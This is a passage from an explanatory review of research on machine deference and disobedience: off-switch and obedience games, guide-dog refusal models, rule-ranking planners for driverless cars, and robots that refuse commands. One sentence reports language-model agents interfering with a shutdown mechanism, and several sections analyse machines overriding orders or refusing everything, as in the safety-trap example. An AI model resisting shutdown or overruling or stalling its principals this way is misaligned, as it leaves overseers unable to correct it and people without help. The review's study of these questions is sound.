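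In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making robots as unsure as possible. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### Does the argument for waiting survive?

Later work has kept the central idea but questioned the assumptions around it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. The paper calls the bell curve and error formula assumed above typically unrealistic, but the original result for a human who never errs doesn't depend on either.

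In the original game, the robot is uncertain from the start about what the person wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, instead have the robot learn this from comparisons. In their example, a robot learns how much butter a cook likes in her risotto from pairs of recipes that she has ranked. Like a real cook, she chooses almost at random between two recipes that she likes about equally. They find that, as in the original game, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. This result applies to robots that try to maximise a person's utility. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Thornley has proposed a different design, an agent with no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, which wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal.

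Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why even an uncertain machine might not defer. It may not value learning, and if it does, it may not be certain to learn what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their game, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. A household robot that could read her diary might disable its switch and find out whether she needs the papers before deciding.

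Asking also has no downside in the game. If interrupting the owner reduced her payoff by more than 2, the robot in the example would do better not to ask. On the road, asking can do much more harm, because a car that needs to brake at once, like the Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg, has no time to consult anyone.

### Orders and the preferences behind them

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action. More often, a person gives an order and the machine has to decide whether she meant it. Suppose a passenger orders a car to take the quieter of two equally fast routes on 19 mornings and the noisier one on the twentieth. An obedient car takes the noisier route, but a car that infers her preferences from all 20 orders may conclude that she pressed the wrong button and take the quieter one.

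*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot's choice between obeying a human's order and doing something else. At each step, the robot can take any of several actions and sees each one's features, such as noise and travel time. An action's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the human cares about it. The human knows these weights, but the robot doesn't. She orders an action, and is more likely to order one with a higher value. The robot then carries out the order or takes a different action. It can infer her weights from her orders, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

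"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra value it produces, on average, compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any advantage requires some disobedience. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the weights a person gives to different features of an outcome, never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. As the robot learns the true weights, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best one available. People who err more leave more room for improvement, but their orders are also worse evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

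The team tested a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the human's past orders most probable. Each simulated choice had ten actions, each with ten features. The weights and features were drawn at random from bell curves, and the simulated human had a moderate rate of error (β = 2). The robot soon produced more value than an obedient one and approached the maximum possible advantage, while obeying less often.

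This robot obeys the first order as long as some set of weights could make that order the best choice. For example, suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the human orders the middle one. The third action is better if the weights add up to a positive number, and the first is better if they add up to a negative number. The robot therefore concludes that the order must be a mistake, although the human may care about something missing from the robot's list of features.

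A wrong model of what the human wants can remove a robot's advantage over one that always obeys. If a passenger orders the noisy route to stop at a pharmacy, but the car's model covers only noise and travel time, the car will overrule a correct order. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient, but it still reached the maximum advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

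A wrong estimate of β, which describes how often the human errs, affects the maximum likelihood robot less than the robot that is optimal under a correct model. Changing β multiplies all of the maximum likelihood robot's estimated weights by the same number, which leaves its ranking of actions unchanged. The other robot's ranking can change, because that robot combines the orders with prior beliefs, and β determines how much the orders count relative to those beliefs.

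Milli and colleagues also built a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks separately whether any weights in its model could explain each one. With a good model, nearly all should pass. If too many fail, the robot treats its model as incomplete and goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

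The test is useful, but it can only find gaps that show up in the first ten orders, and a passenger may not need the pharmacy until the fiftieth trip. The simulations also leave out the lasting effects of mistakes, because each round is independent of the one before. After a terrible choice, the robot faces a fresh set of actions, and the same human gives orders in the same way. In reality, she might be injured, or she might have stopped trusting the robot and begun to phrase her orders differently.

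Predictability is also a problem, because a fully trained robot makes its own behaviour harder for the human to predict, even though it makes the outcome easier to predict. It refuses an order exactly when a better action is available. She wouldn't give such an order if she could recognise it, so she doesn't expect the refusals.

### When the machine has private information

In both models the human knows at least as much as the robot about what matters, and the robot's only reason to overrule her is that she sometimes chooses badly. But a robot may also have seen something she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can justify acting without permission even if the human reasons perfectly.

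In their example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on only one version, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero:

| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
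|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can judge only by her own version. She refuses on 1.0, because the code is as likely to crash the computer as to work, and agrees on 2.0, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs the code for 1.0 without asking, since at worst that code fails harmlessly, and asks only about the code for 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

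Garber and colleagues also prove more generally that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make the decision alone without any loss. They construct a case in which the machine asks less often when the human learns more, contrary to what one might expect. In this case, the human used to see only the first digit of her version number and now sees all of it. The assistant's best strategy is then to run one type of code at once and ask about the other, so that she can infer from a question which type it has found.

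An assistant that can report everything it has observed has no need to disobey, because it can always leave the decision to the human. If it can report only part of what it has observed, communication doesn't reliably help, and can even make the assistant's best strategy less deferential. A robotic guide that could explain that a van is approaching fast from the left would have less reason to refuse an order to cross, if it had time to explain and the person had time to listen.

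### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler when only the dog can see a hazard. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The handler leads by proposing an action, and the dog either obeys, so the action happens, or refuses, so nothing changes.

Each proposal reaches the goal, harms the leader or does neither. The leader can recognise a proposal that reaches the goal but can't tell harmful proposals from the remaining harmless ones. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The leader gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if harmed, and either event ends the game. The follower gains 1 for refusing a harmful proposal and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one. It gets nothing for reaching the goal, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In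 a version for training learning software, the follower also loses 1 for obeying a harmful proposal.

Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the follower should refuse harmful proposals and obey the rest, and that the leader then reaches the goal in a finite number of steps if a safe path exists. If there isn't one, the pair is in a *safety trap*, a set of situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads only to another situation in the set. For example, a blind pedestrian may be on a traffic island between two streams of vehicles that never stop. She can walk up and down the island unharmed, but her guide dog refuses every order to step off it, so she never gets home.

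This reward scheme gives the follower an incentive to stay in the trap. If the handler orders it into the road 100 times, it gains 100 points by refusing, but it gains nothing by guiding her home. Hornig and Mirsky recognise this but argue that the leader can prevent it by repeatedly proposing actions that reach the goal, since the follower loses a point each time it refuses one.

That works when the goal is one step away, because the leader can then recognise the right proposal. It is less convincing when the goal is further away. Suppose the handler stands at a kerb and can go in four directions. Three lead into traffic, and the fourth leads to a refuge from which she can reach the far side in one more step. She can't tell them apart, so she picks one at random each time. A dog that refuses only harmful orders earns 3 points on average before she picks the safe direction, and then the game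 is nearly over. A dog that refuses everything gains a point with probability 3/4 and loses one with probability 1/4, so it averages half a point per order. After 100 orders it has about 50 points, even though it has kept her at the kerb when a safe path was available.

Removing the reward for correct refusals would fix this example. If the follower can only lose points, either by obeying harmful orders or by refusing harmless ones, the careful dog scores zero and the dog that refuses everything loses a quarter of a point per order. Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in giving their follower no reward for reaching the goal, since a designer could then build a safety device that needs no information about the user's plans. The change would keep that advantage, because the score would still depend on the follower's accuracy and not on reaching the goal.

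Their proof also requires a follower that never makes mistakes. They acknowledge that real systems do make mistakes, and that this makes safety traps especially dangerous. If the follower misses 1% of harmful proposals, the chance that it obeys at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The longer the pair stays in the trap, the more likely the handler is to be hurt. A follower that sees hazards where there are none could also create a trap on an ordinary street by refusing the only safe way across.

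Finally, nothing moves in the game unless the leader moves it. A real pedestrian can often escape a trap by waiting, because the lights change or a driver stops. The follower also treats refusal as perfectly safe, but refusing can be dangerous for a person standing in the road or a car stopped in a live lane. Hornig and Mirsky suggest that later work study environments that change and followers that can propose an alternative. Their follower can only obey or refuse, whereas the five-step model of intelligent disobedience that Mirsky describes elsewhere includes mediation with the user.

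### What the proofs leave open

All three models imply that unconditional obedience is best only when the person has the relevant information and uses it well. In these models, a machine that departs from her instructions needs either better information than she has or good evidence that she has made a mistake. In both cases it also needs an accurate idea of how reliable its own judgement is. None of the models supports a machine that departs because it has better goals than the person it serves.

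A proof can't establish that a real machine meets these conditions. The household robot's decision changed when its confidence went from 80% to 98%, and the owner would have no easy way to check which figure was right. Designers would have to measure how often people wrongly stop the machine, and how often it is wrong about them, in the settings where it will operate.

A machine's goal is just as hard to establish. The robots in the off-switch game and in Milli and colleagues' model try to do what is best for the person because they are defined that way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that many agents that care about human preferences would want to shut down when asked, since ignoring the request tends to risk a worse outcome. This argument hardly applies to agents that don't care about those preferences. In experiments cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering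 of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), some language-model agents interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. This resembles what the off-switch game predicts for a machine with a fixed goal, but the paper cautions that avoiding shutdown in a test doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

Each of the three models also has only one person and one machine, and the payoffs cover only those two, which leaves out everyone else on a street. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several agents, but the payoffs would still need to include a pedestrian who never gave the machine an order. No one in the three models benefits from being able to predict the machine's behavior, so the payoffs also omit the harm that an unexpected swerve can do to nearby drivers.

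## How driving software is written to break traffic rules

A driverless car's planner is the software that compares possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. The simplest way to keep it lawful is to delete every path that breaks a rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of research on building traffic law into driving software, describes a system that does this by switching off overtaking when it recognises a no-passing zone. If a broken-down truck blocks the lane in such a zone, the car can only wait behind it.

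Engineers can also write exceptions to the rules. In one framework that Manas and colleagues describe, the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and a second layer allows crossing to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The software can then record that a crossing was justified. But an exception for stalled vehicles doesn't cover a fallen tree, so engineers have to keep adding exceptions as they think of other obstacles. Ranking the rules covers more cases because the ranking already determines which rule gives way when two conflict.

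### Rules as measurements

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the ranked approach they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule is a function that takes one possible future, including everyone else's movements on the road, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. The system does not exclude any path in advance, because sometimes every path is bad and the car still has to take one.

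How designers measure a violation affects how badly the car will break a rule. Censi and colleagues start with a rule for a 45 km/h limit that returns 0 if the car stays below the limit and 1 if it ever goes above. Under this rule, a car with a good reason to speed has no reason to speed only a little, since 46 km/h and 90 km/h both score 1. They then suggest counting the time spent above the limit, but 4 seconds at 100 km/h would score better than 10 seconds at 50. Their third version multiplies the time by the excess speed, so the fast option scores worse, at 4 × 55 = 220 compared with 10 × 5 = 50 for the slow one.

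They treat collisions the same way. Under a rule that measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, the car should still brake as hard as it can when a collision is unavoidable. A rule that only forbids hitting anyone is no help at that point.

### The blocked lane, worked through

In minimum-violation planning, the planner compares two paths on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. In the general version, some rules may have no ranking relative to each other. Path *x* is then at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-ranked rule less.

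Suppose the broken-down truck leaves a gap in the lane just wide enough for the car. The car can wait, squeeze through the gap, or cross the solid line and pass at a comfortable distance. The numbers below are invented, but the case follows an example by Censi and colleagues. The clearance rule requires 1 metre between the car and the truck.

| Path | Collision (impact speed) | Blocked (1 = yes) | Clearance (metres short) | Solid line (seconds across) |
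|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze through | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a truck blocks the lane, and the car can wait behind it, squeeze past it, or cross a solid line to go around it. The designers have ranked four rules, from most to least important: avoid collisions, avoid staying blocked, keep enough clearance, and stay behind the solid line. All three options tie on the first rule. Waiting loses on the second and squeezing past loses on the third, so the car crosses the line. If the designers swap the last two rules, the car squeezes past. If they move the rule about staying blocked to the bottom, it waits. Each ranking gives a single answer, but that answer depends on the order the designers choose.

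If a motorcycle is coming the other way and the car predicts that crossing would end in a collision at 15 metres per second, crossing drops to last place in all three rankings, because the collision rule comes first in each. The car may cross the line only when crossing is the least bad path on the rules that rank higher. Because a violation of the line rule is measured in seconds, a path that spends 3 seconds over the line ranks above an otherwise equal one that spends 4.

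Censi and colleagues tested the planning software for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the way, ranking the clearance rule above the lane rule and then the reverse. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle when the lane rule did.

All of this depends on the car's predictions. If its sensors miss the motorcycle, the collision column shows 0 and the car pulls out, even though it has followed its ranking perfectly. If they detect a truck that isn't there, the car crosses the line unnecessarily. A rulebook specifies what the car should do given the facts, so it does little to prevent the false alarms that determined the result of the earlier calculation of right and wrong departures.

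Strict ranking also goes wrong when risks are tiny. Suppose the chance of a collision is 1 in 20 million if the car waits and 1 in 10 million if it crosses. If the top rule is to minimize that chance, the car waits, however long the queue behind it becomes. Designers can tell the planner to ignore differences below some threshold, but then they have to decide how much extra risk to accept to avoid a traffic jam, a decision that strict ranking seemed to make unnecessary.

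### Weights

The usual alternative is to assign every violation a penalty and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose running a red light adds 100 points and each second of delay adds 1. At a light that stays red for two minutes, waiting would add 120 points, so the small penalties for delay together outweigh a serious violation and the car drives through. A ranking that puts the red light above delay would keep the car waiting however long the light stayed red, which is right if the light is working but wrong if it is broken and will stay red all night.

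Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) criticise several well-known tests of driving software for adding up weighted scores, because the totals hide which objective was supposed to come first. Their own set of simulated tests, *ScenicRules*, also scores a car's violations with a weighted sum, but each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. Three ranked rules get weights of 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking both of the others. Weights can therefore reproduce a ranking exactly if a car can only break a rule or keep it. If violations are measured by degree, such as in seconds of delay, a large enough violation of a minor rule can outweigh a violation of a more important one, whatever the fixed weights.

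Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, accept this compromise to gain speed. Solving for safety first, then for traffic law, then for comfort takes several rounds of optimisation, and a moving car has little time for that. Their controller, which they developed at the truck-automation company TORC Robotics, solves one problem instead. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers and multiplies the square of each tier's violation by a weight:

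| Tier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety | 100,000,000 |
| Traffic regulation | 100,000 |
| Comfort | 100 |
| Efficiency | 1 |

They say that these weights push violations towards the lower tiers but don't guarantee the order. In their settings, the controller tries to keep 3 metres from other road users and measures any shortfall in squared metres. A shortfall of 0.01, which is less than 2 millimetres of distance, adds a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.01² = 10,000 points. Exceeding the speed limit by half a metre per second adds 100,000 × 0.5² = 25,000. The controller would therefore come slightly too close rather than speed, and few people would object. Under a strict ranking, it would speed to keep the full 3 metres.

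The team ran the controller in simulation on 150 complicated scenes that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had recorded on real roads. It planned 3 seconds ahead and replanned ten times a second. With a limit on computing time, half of the calculations took less than about 28 milliseconds and the slowest took 104. The controller complied with sixteen safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of what the human driver had done and about 91.5% to 92% for two simpler planners. Its compliance depended on giving the four tiers of rules different weights. When the team weighted them all equally, the shortfall against the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, and raising all four to the top weight widened it slightly further, to 1.03 points.

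The average hides drops of more than 2 points each in compliance with the rules on staying on the drivable surface and within the speed limit. These drops occurred mostly in scenes where the controller's path differed greatly from the human's. Twelve of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including the one on stop signs, had no term of their own in the controller. The simulator also gave the controller the exact position of everything, which no sensor can provide.

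Hajieghrary and colleagues also found that scoring a car on how closely it follows the human driver's path penalises it for passing the truck on a different safe path. The controller scored about 10 points worse on the two further rules that measured closeness to that path, although it drove about as lawfully.

The controller logs how far it relaxes each rule on every cycle, so an engineer can check afterwards which rules it relaxed and by how much. Hajieghrary and colleagues interpret the log as confirming their priorities. Most of the relaxation was to the planned-route rule, which the controller relaxed on about 17% of steps, compared with 2.5% for collision distance. But the route rule is in the same tier as the speed limit, which the controller relaxed on only 1.6% of steps, less often than either collision distance or the road edge. How often the controller relaxes a rule depends on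 how hard the rule is to satisfy as well as on its rank, so the comparison with the untiered version is better evidence.

### A fixed checker around a free planner

All these methods assume that engineers can write down the planner's objectives. A planner that has learned from examples may have no written objectives, but engineers can still add a simpler program that checks each plan before the car carries it out. If a plan fails the check, the program substitutes something safer, usually braking. Manas and colleagues describe such checkers, including some whose code researchers have proved correct by computer, so that a programming error can't let a violation through.

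Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a well-known set of rules for such a checker. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It defines, among other things, how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

d = *v*ᵣ*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*ᵣ + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*𝒻² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the car behind and *v*𝒻 the speed of the car in front. The formula is for the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. The rear car accelerates at *a* for the time *t* it takes to respond, then brakes at only *b*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

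If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *t* = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres. When the gap falls below that, the checker makes the car brake, regardless of the planner's output. At greater distances, the checker does not restrict the planner.

A car that always keeps these distances and responds as required will not cause a collision, provided that the assumptions hold. Engineers can prove this without knowing how the planner works. But if the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, it would hit the stopped car at about 38 km/h, starting from the same 40 metres. The proof also assumes that the sensors locate the other car correctly, and it doesn't cover collisions that other people cause.

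A checker allows departures only if its designers leave out the rules the car may need to break. A checker that enforces only safe distances lets the planner cross a solid line when the oncoming lane is clear for long enough, but if it also enforces solid lines, the car will stay behind the truck no matter how good the planner is. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore treat only the vehicle's physical limits, such as braking and steering, as absolute. Their controller can relax even the collision distance, because an absolute rule leaves the software with no solution when the car can't obey it.

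Censi and colleagues say that a rulebook can also capture the "responsibility" in the name by splitting the collision rule in two and ranking collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those somebody else causes. They tested this by falsely indicating to their planner that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. Their car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time.

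When the planner treated all collisions alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and so a gentler impact. When it gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be its own fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking leads to a harder crash but avoids blame. It also protects the driver in the opposite lane, who was where they were supposed to be and, under the first ranking, would have been hit by a car crossing the line.

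### Training a model on the Highway Code

Rules can also shape a learned planner during training. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that turns a camera image, the car's state and a navigation instruction into throttle and steering commands and a written explanation. They first trained it to imitate an automated expert driver in a simulator. The model then proposed four actions for each scene, and a separate program scored each action on three parts of the British Highway Code: adapting speed to conditions, keeping a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. An action scored +1 for each applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for each it didn't. The reward was the average of these scores plus a small bonus for each rule satisfied, minus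 a penalty for straying from what the expert did.

On about 3,600 test images, the best training method raised the share of rule checks the model passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. Despite the high starting average, the model trained by imitation alone never slowed as required for pedestrians who had priority. After the rule training, it always did. On icy roads, its compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. Its score for following distance improved much less, from 0.75 to about 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, perhaps because the right distance keeps changing with the car in front.

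These results come from single images and short predictions, and the model did not drive the simulated car in the test. In both training and testing, the scoring program got most of its description of each scene from a second AI model. If the second model missed a pedestrian, the driving model could ignore her and still pass.

This method also doesn't rank the rules. Suppose all three apply and one action satisfies the speed and distance rules but fails to give way to a pedestrian. It scores (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.37 with the bonus. An action that gives way but breaks the other two rules scores about −0.32, so the car would earn a higher reward for not giving way. This probably made no difference in the experiment, because the three rules usually all require slowing down and rarely conflict. It would matter if the list also included a rule against blocking the road.

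The scoring program shapes the model's habits during training, but Dagda and colleagues don't describe it as checking the car's actions on the road, as a rulebook would. A separate part of the model generates the explanations, so when the explanation is "I slowed for the pedestrian", the car may have slowed for another reason. Such an explanation is much less useful to an accident investigator than a log of which rule the car broke and by how much.

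### Rules for being predictable

A rulebook can include rules meant to make the car easier for others to predict. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules and sorted them into groups, including one for this purpose that they call "social interpretability". Their default ranking puts it fourth among the five groups they tested against human opinion, below rules on collisions, keeping to the correct parts of the road and leaving enough space, but above precautions against more remote risks. They suggest moving it up in dense traffic, where hesitant or ambiguous driving can be dangerous.

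Volunteers had compared pairs of possible paths in 92 traffic situations, and the default rulebook's choice matched their preference 80.9% of the time. A typical volunteer agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so no single ranking could have done much better. A machine-learning model trained on the volunteers' answers reached 82.3%, but nobody can tell from the model why it ranks one path above another.

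When several pedestrians were walking very close to the car, the rulebook recommended an evasive manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, to restore the required distance, but most volunteers wanted the car to hold its course. When the researchers let a program reorder the groups to fit people's answers here, predictability moved above distance. The researchers suggest that responsibility explains the result, since the pedestrians had reduced the distance by approaching the car. Perhaps the volunteers also thought that pedestrians close to a car are safer if it does what they expect.

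Reordering the groups separately for each situation raised agreement to about 86%. That seems a small gain for the loss of predictability. A car that ranks its rules differently in each situation is harder to predict than one with a single ranking, even if people approve of each choice. The volunteers were also comparing complete paths, so their answers show which behaviour they would accept, but not whether a pedestrian could have guessed what the car was about to do.

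### Ethical goal functions

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) think that neither today's traffic rules nor a special set for automated cars would be adequate. They examined two violations that might reduce danger: exceeding the speed limit and mounting the pavement.

The case against today's traffic rules is that they were written for people, and people enforce them. A driver who creeps over the limit or clips a kerb on an empty street usually goes unpenalised, because no police officer saw it or the officer let it go. An automated car records its own speed and position, so it documents every small breach. If prosecutors acted on all of them, the courts would have many more cases, and if they acted on none, the limit would mean something different for software than for human drivers. Standards such as "due care" are also hard to apply, because a car driving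 at exactly the posted limit could still be driving carelessly in fog.

Reed and colleagues reject a special code for automated cars because its writers couldn't foresee every situation either. They also doubt that cars could learn the right behaviour from examples. Collisions are rare, so even a huge dataset of ordinary driving contains few of the cases that matter. A car that imitates good decisions also doesn't learn the values behind them, and it can't justify its decisions to a court afterwards.

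One proposal is for governments, with advice from citizens and interested parties, to define "ethical goal functions" for the cars to pursue. A goal function gives each predicted result a score, so that the car can compare actions that no rule covers. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind a driverless car that can let it through only by mounting the pavement. If holding the ambulance up adds a 1-in-5,000 chance of a death, and mounting a pavement that looks empty adds a 1-in-100,000 chance, a function that counts expected deaths favours mounting it. Outside a school at home time, the second figure might be 1 in 1,000, and the car should stay where it is. These probabilities are invented, and a real car would have to estimate them within seconds.

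The proposal addresses a weakness of strict rankings, since a ranking that puts pedestrians' safety first without exception would rule out even the smaller risk for the patient's sake. But a function that adds up harms has to weight them, which brings back the problem of the red light. The public would have to decide how much danger to accept to avoid a given delay, and people who can agree that safety comes before comfort may find it much harder to agree on a number.

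Reed and colleagues would let the functions differ between regions, change over time and leave manufacturers some room for their own driving styles. They also insist that a car must behave in ways other road users can predict, and suggest that unpredictable driving might itself count in law as inconsiderate. These aims are in tension. A pedestrian can learn that cars stop at red lights, but if the functions change at the border and again with the next update, she can't learn what to expect unless the cars' visible behaviour stays much the same.

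### Testing for common sense

Whatever method a manufacturer uses, somebody has to test whether the car breaks rules at sensible moments. Philosophers and psychologists often discuss this through versions of the trolley problem, in which a car must choose whom to kill. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, find such dilemmas of little use to engineers and lawyers, because they usually offer two options with known outcomes, a choice drivers hardly ever face. They would still use well-chosen situations to reveal how a driver thinks, but they would choose different ones and include them when testing cars on the rules of the road. Examiners presume that a person who passes a short driving test has the common sense to handle situations the test didn't cover, but De Freitas and colleagues argue that they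 shouldn't presume the same of a car.

The broken-down truck would make a reasonable test. An examiner could run it with the oncoming lane empty, then with a cyclist hidden beyond a bend, then with the truck replaced by a car waiting to turn. A car with common sense would pass in the first case, hold back in the second, and treat the third as ordinary traffic. A car with a fixed exception for stationary vehicles might handle only the first case correctly.

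Simulated tests can run many such variations. *ScenicRules* includes 200 common situations and 27 that its developers reconstructed from collision reports in California, and it varies details such as speed and braking force in each. Chang and colleagues tested two basic driving programs, and both broke at least one rule in most runs, from 77% to more than 99% depending on the program and the type of situation. Even a slight breach counts, so these figures are a poor measure of danger. The combinations of broken rules are more useful. In one situation, a car turned across the program's path. In some runs the program failed to give way and hit the car. In others it swerved clear but left both its own side of the road and the road itself, which a test that recorded only collisions would have counted as a pass.

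### Who sets the ranking?

Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and regard nearly everything below it as open to discussion. They think nations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, by regulation and after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could fill in the rest. Their framework suits this division of labour because a regulator can leave some rules unranked, as they do with clearance and lane-keeping in their own example, and a manufacturer can add rankings or new rules at the bottom. They prove that such additions never reverse a preference settled by the original rulebook.

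Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* also proposes shared principles for everyone and a driving style for each manufacturer. Companies have a reason of their own to like this arrangement, because after an accident they can point out that the government chose how the rules are ranked. That self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since if each company chose privately, cyclists would share the road with cars following several different secret rankings.

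Writing the rules into software takes considerable work. The software that nuTonomy ran in a limited area had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen groups. Manas and colleagues found that most research since then covers only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving.

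Even a public ranking would leave many decisions to engineers, because a rule's definition can matter as much as its rank. Chang and colleagues' software originally counted a car as on the correct side of the road only if its whole outline was there. When they checked only the car's centre point instead, the rulebook's choice reversed in 69 comparisons. In another study that Manas and colleagues cite, researchers allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5% to match how police enforce them. A regulator who ranked "keep to the speed limit" near the top might be surprised by that allowance.

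The public would probably reject some rankings if it debated them. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. They compare it with a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Both cars left their lane on purpose, and the manoeuvres would have looked much the same from behind.

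### Is a planned exception still a departure?

A car that crosses a solid line under a legal exception is still following its script. The same is true if it crosses because a regulator has adopted a ranking of rules that puts getting past a blocked road above obeying the line.

The difficult case is when the manufacturer's ranking lets the car cross but the law doesn't. The car then departs from its script even though it was programmed to cross, because the law is a part of the script that the manufacturer had no authority to overrule. A court might excuse the crossing, as courts sometimes excuse human drivers who break a rule to prevent something worse, but it would be deciding about blame, not whether the car departed from its script.

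Even a lawful crossing can surprise an oncoming motorcyclist, who hasn't seen the ranking. Manas and colleagues suggest that a car could announce an unexpected but justified manoeuvre on an external display. The display might help a driver waiting behind the truck, but a motorcyclist at 60 km/h would have very little time to read it.

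## Robots that can refuse or intervene

The planners in driverless cars mostly weigh a car's own rules against one another. A robot that works alongside people must also decide whether to follow their orders, and sometimes whether to help someone who is in danger but has given it no order. Engineers have built small robots that make each of these decisions in simple laboratory settings. Their trials show how the mechanisms work and fail, but not how often such robots would decide correctly in a home or on a street.

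### Five checks before accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five questions that a robot should be able to answer before it accepts a command:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do the task?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Permissibility: would doing it violate a principle?

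Most earlier robots that could turn down a command only needed excuses about lack of knowledge or ability. Briggs and Scheutz wanted to cover all five, and they combine the last two in one rule of formal logic:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone → adopt X as a goal

The robot is obliged to carry out a supervisor's order unless the task is reserved for an administrator. It may decline a task that could harm anyone, including itself.

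They demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It sits and stands when a person tells it to. When it is at the edge of a surface, the person tells it to walk forward, and it replies that it cannot because there is no support ahead. The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot accepts this and walks forward at the next order.

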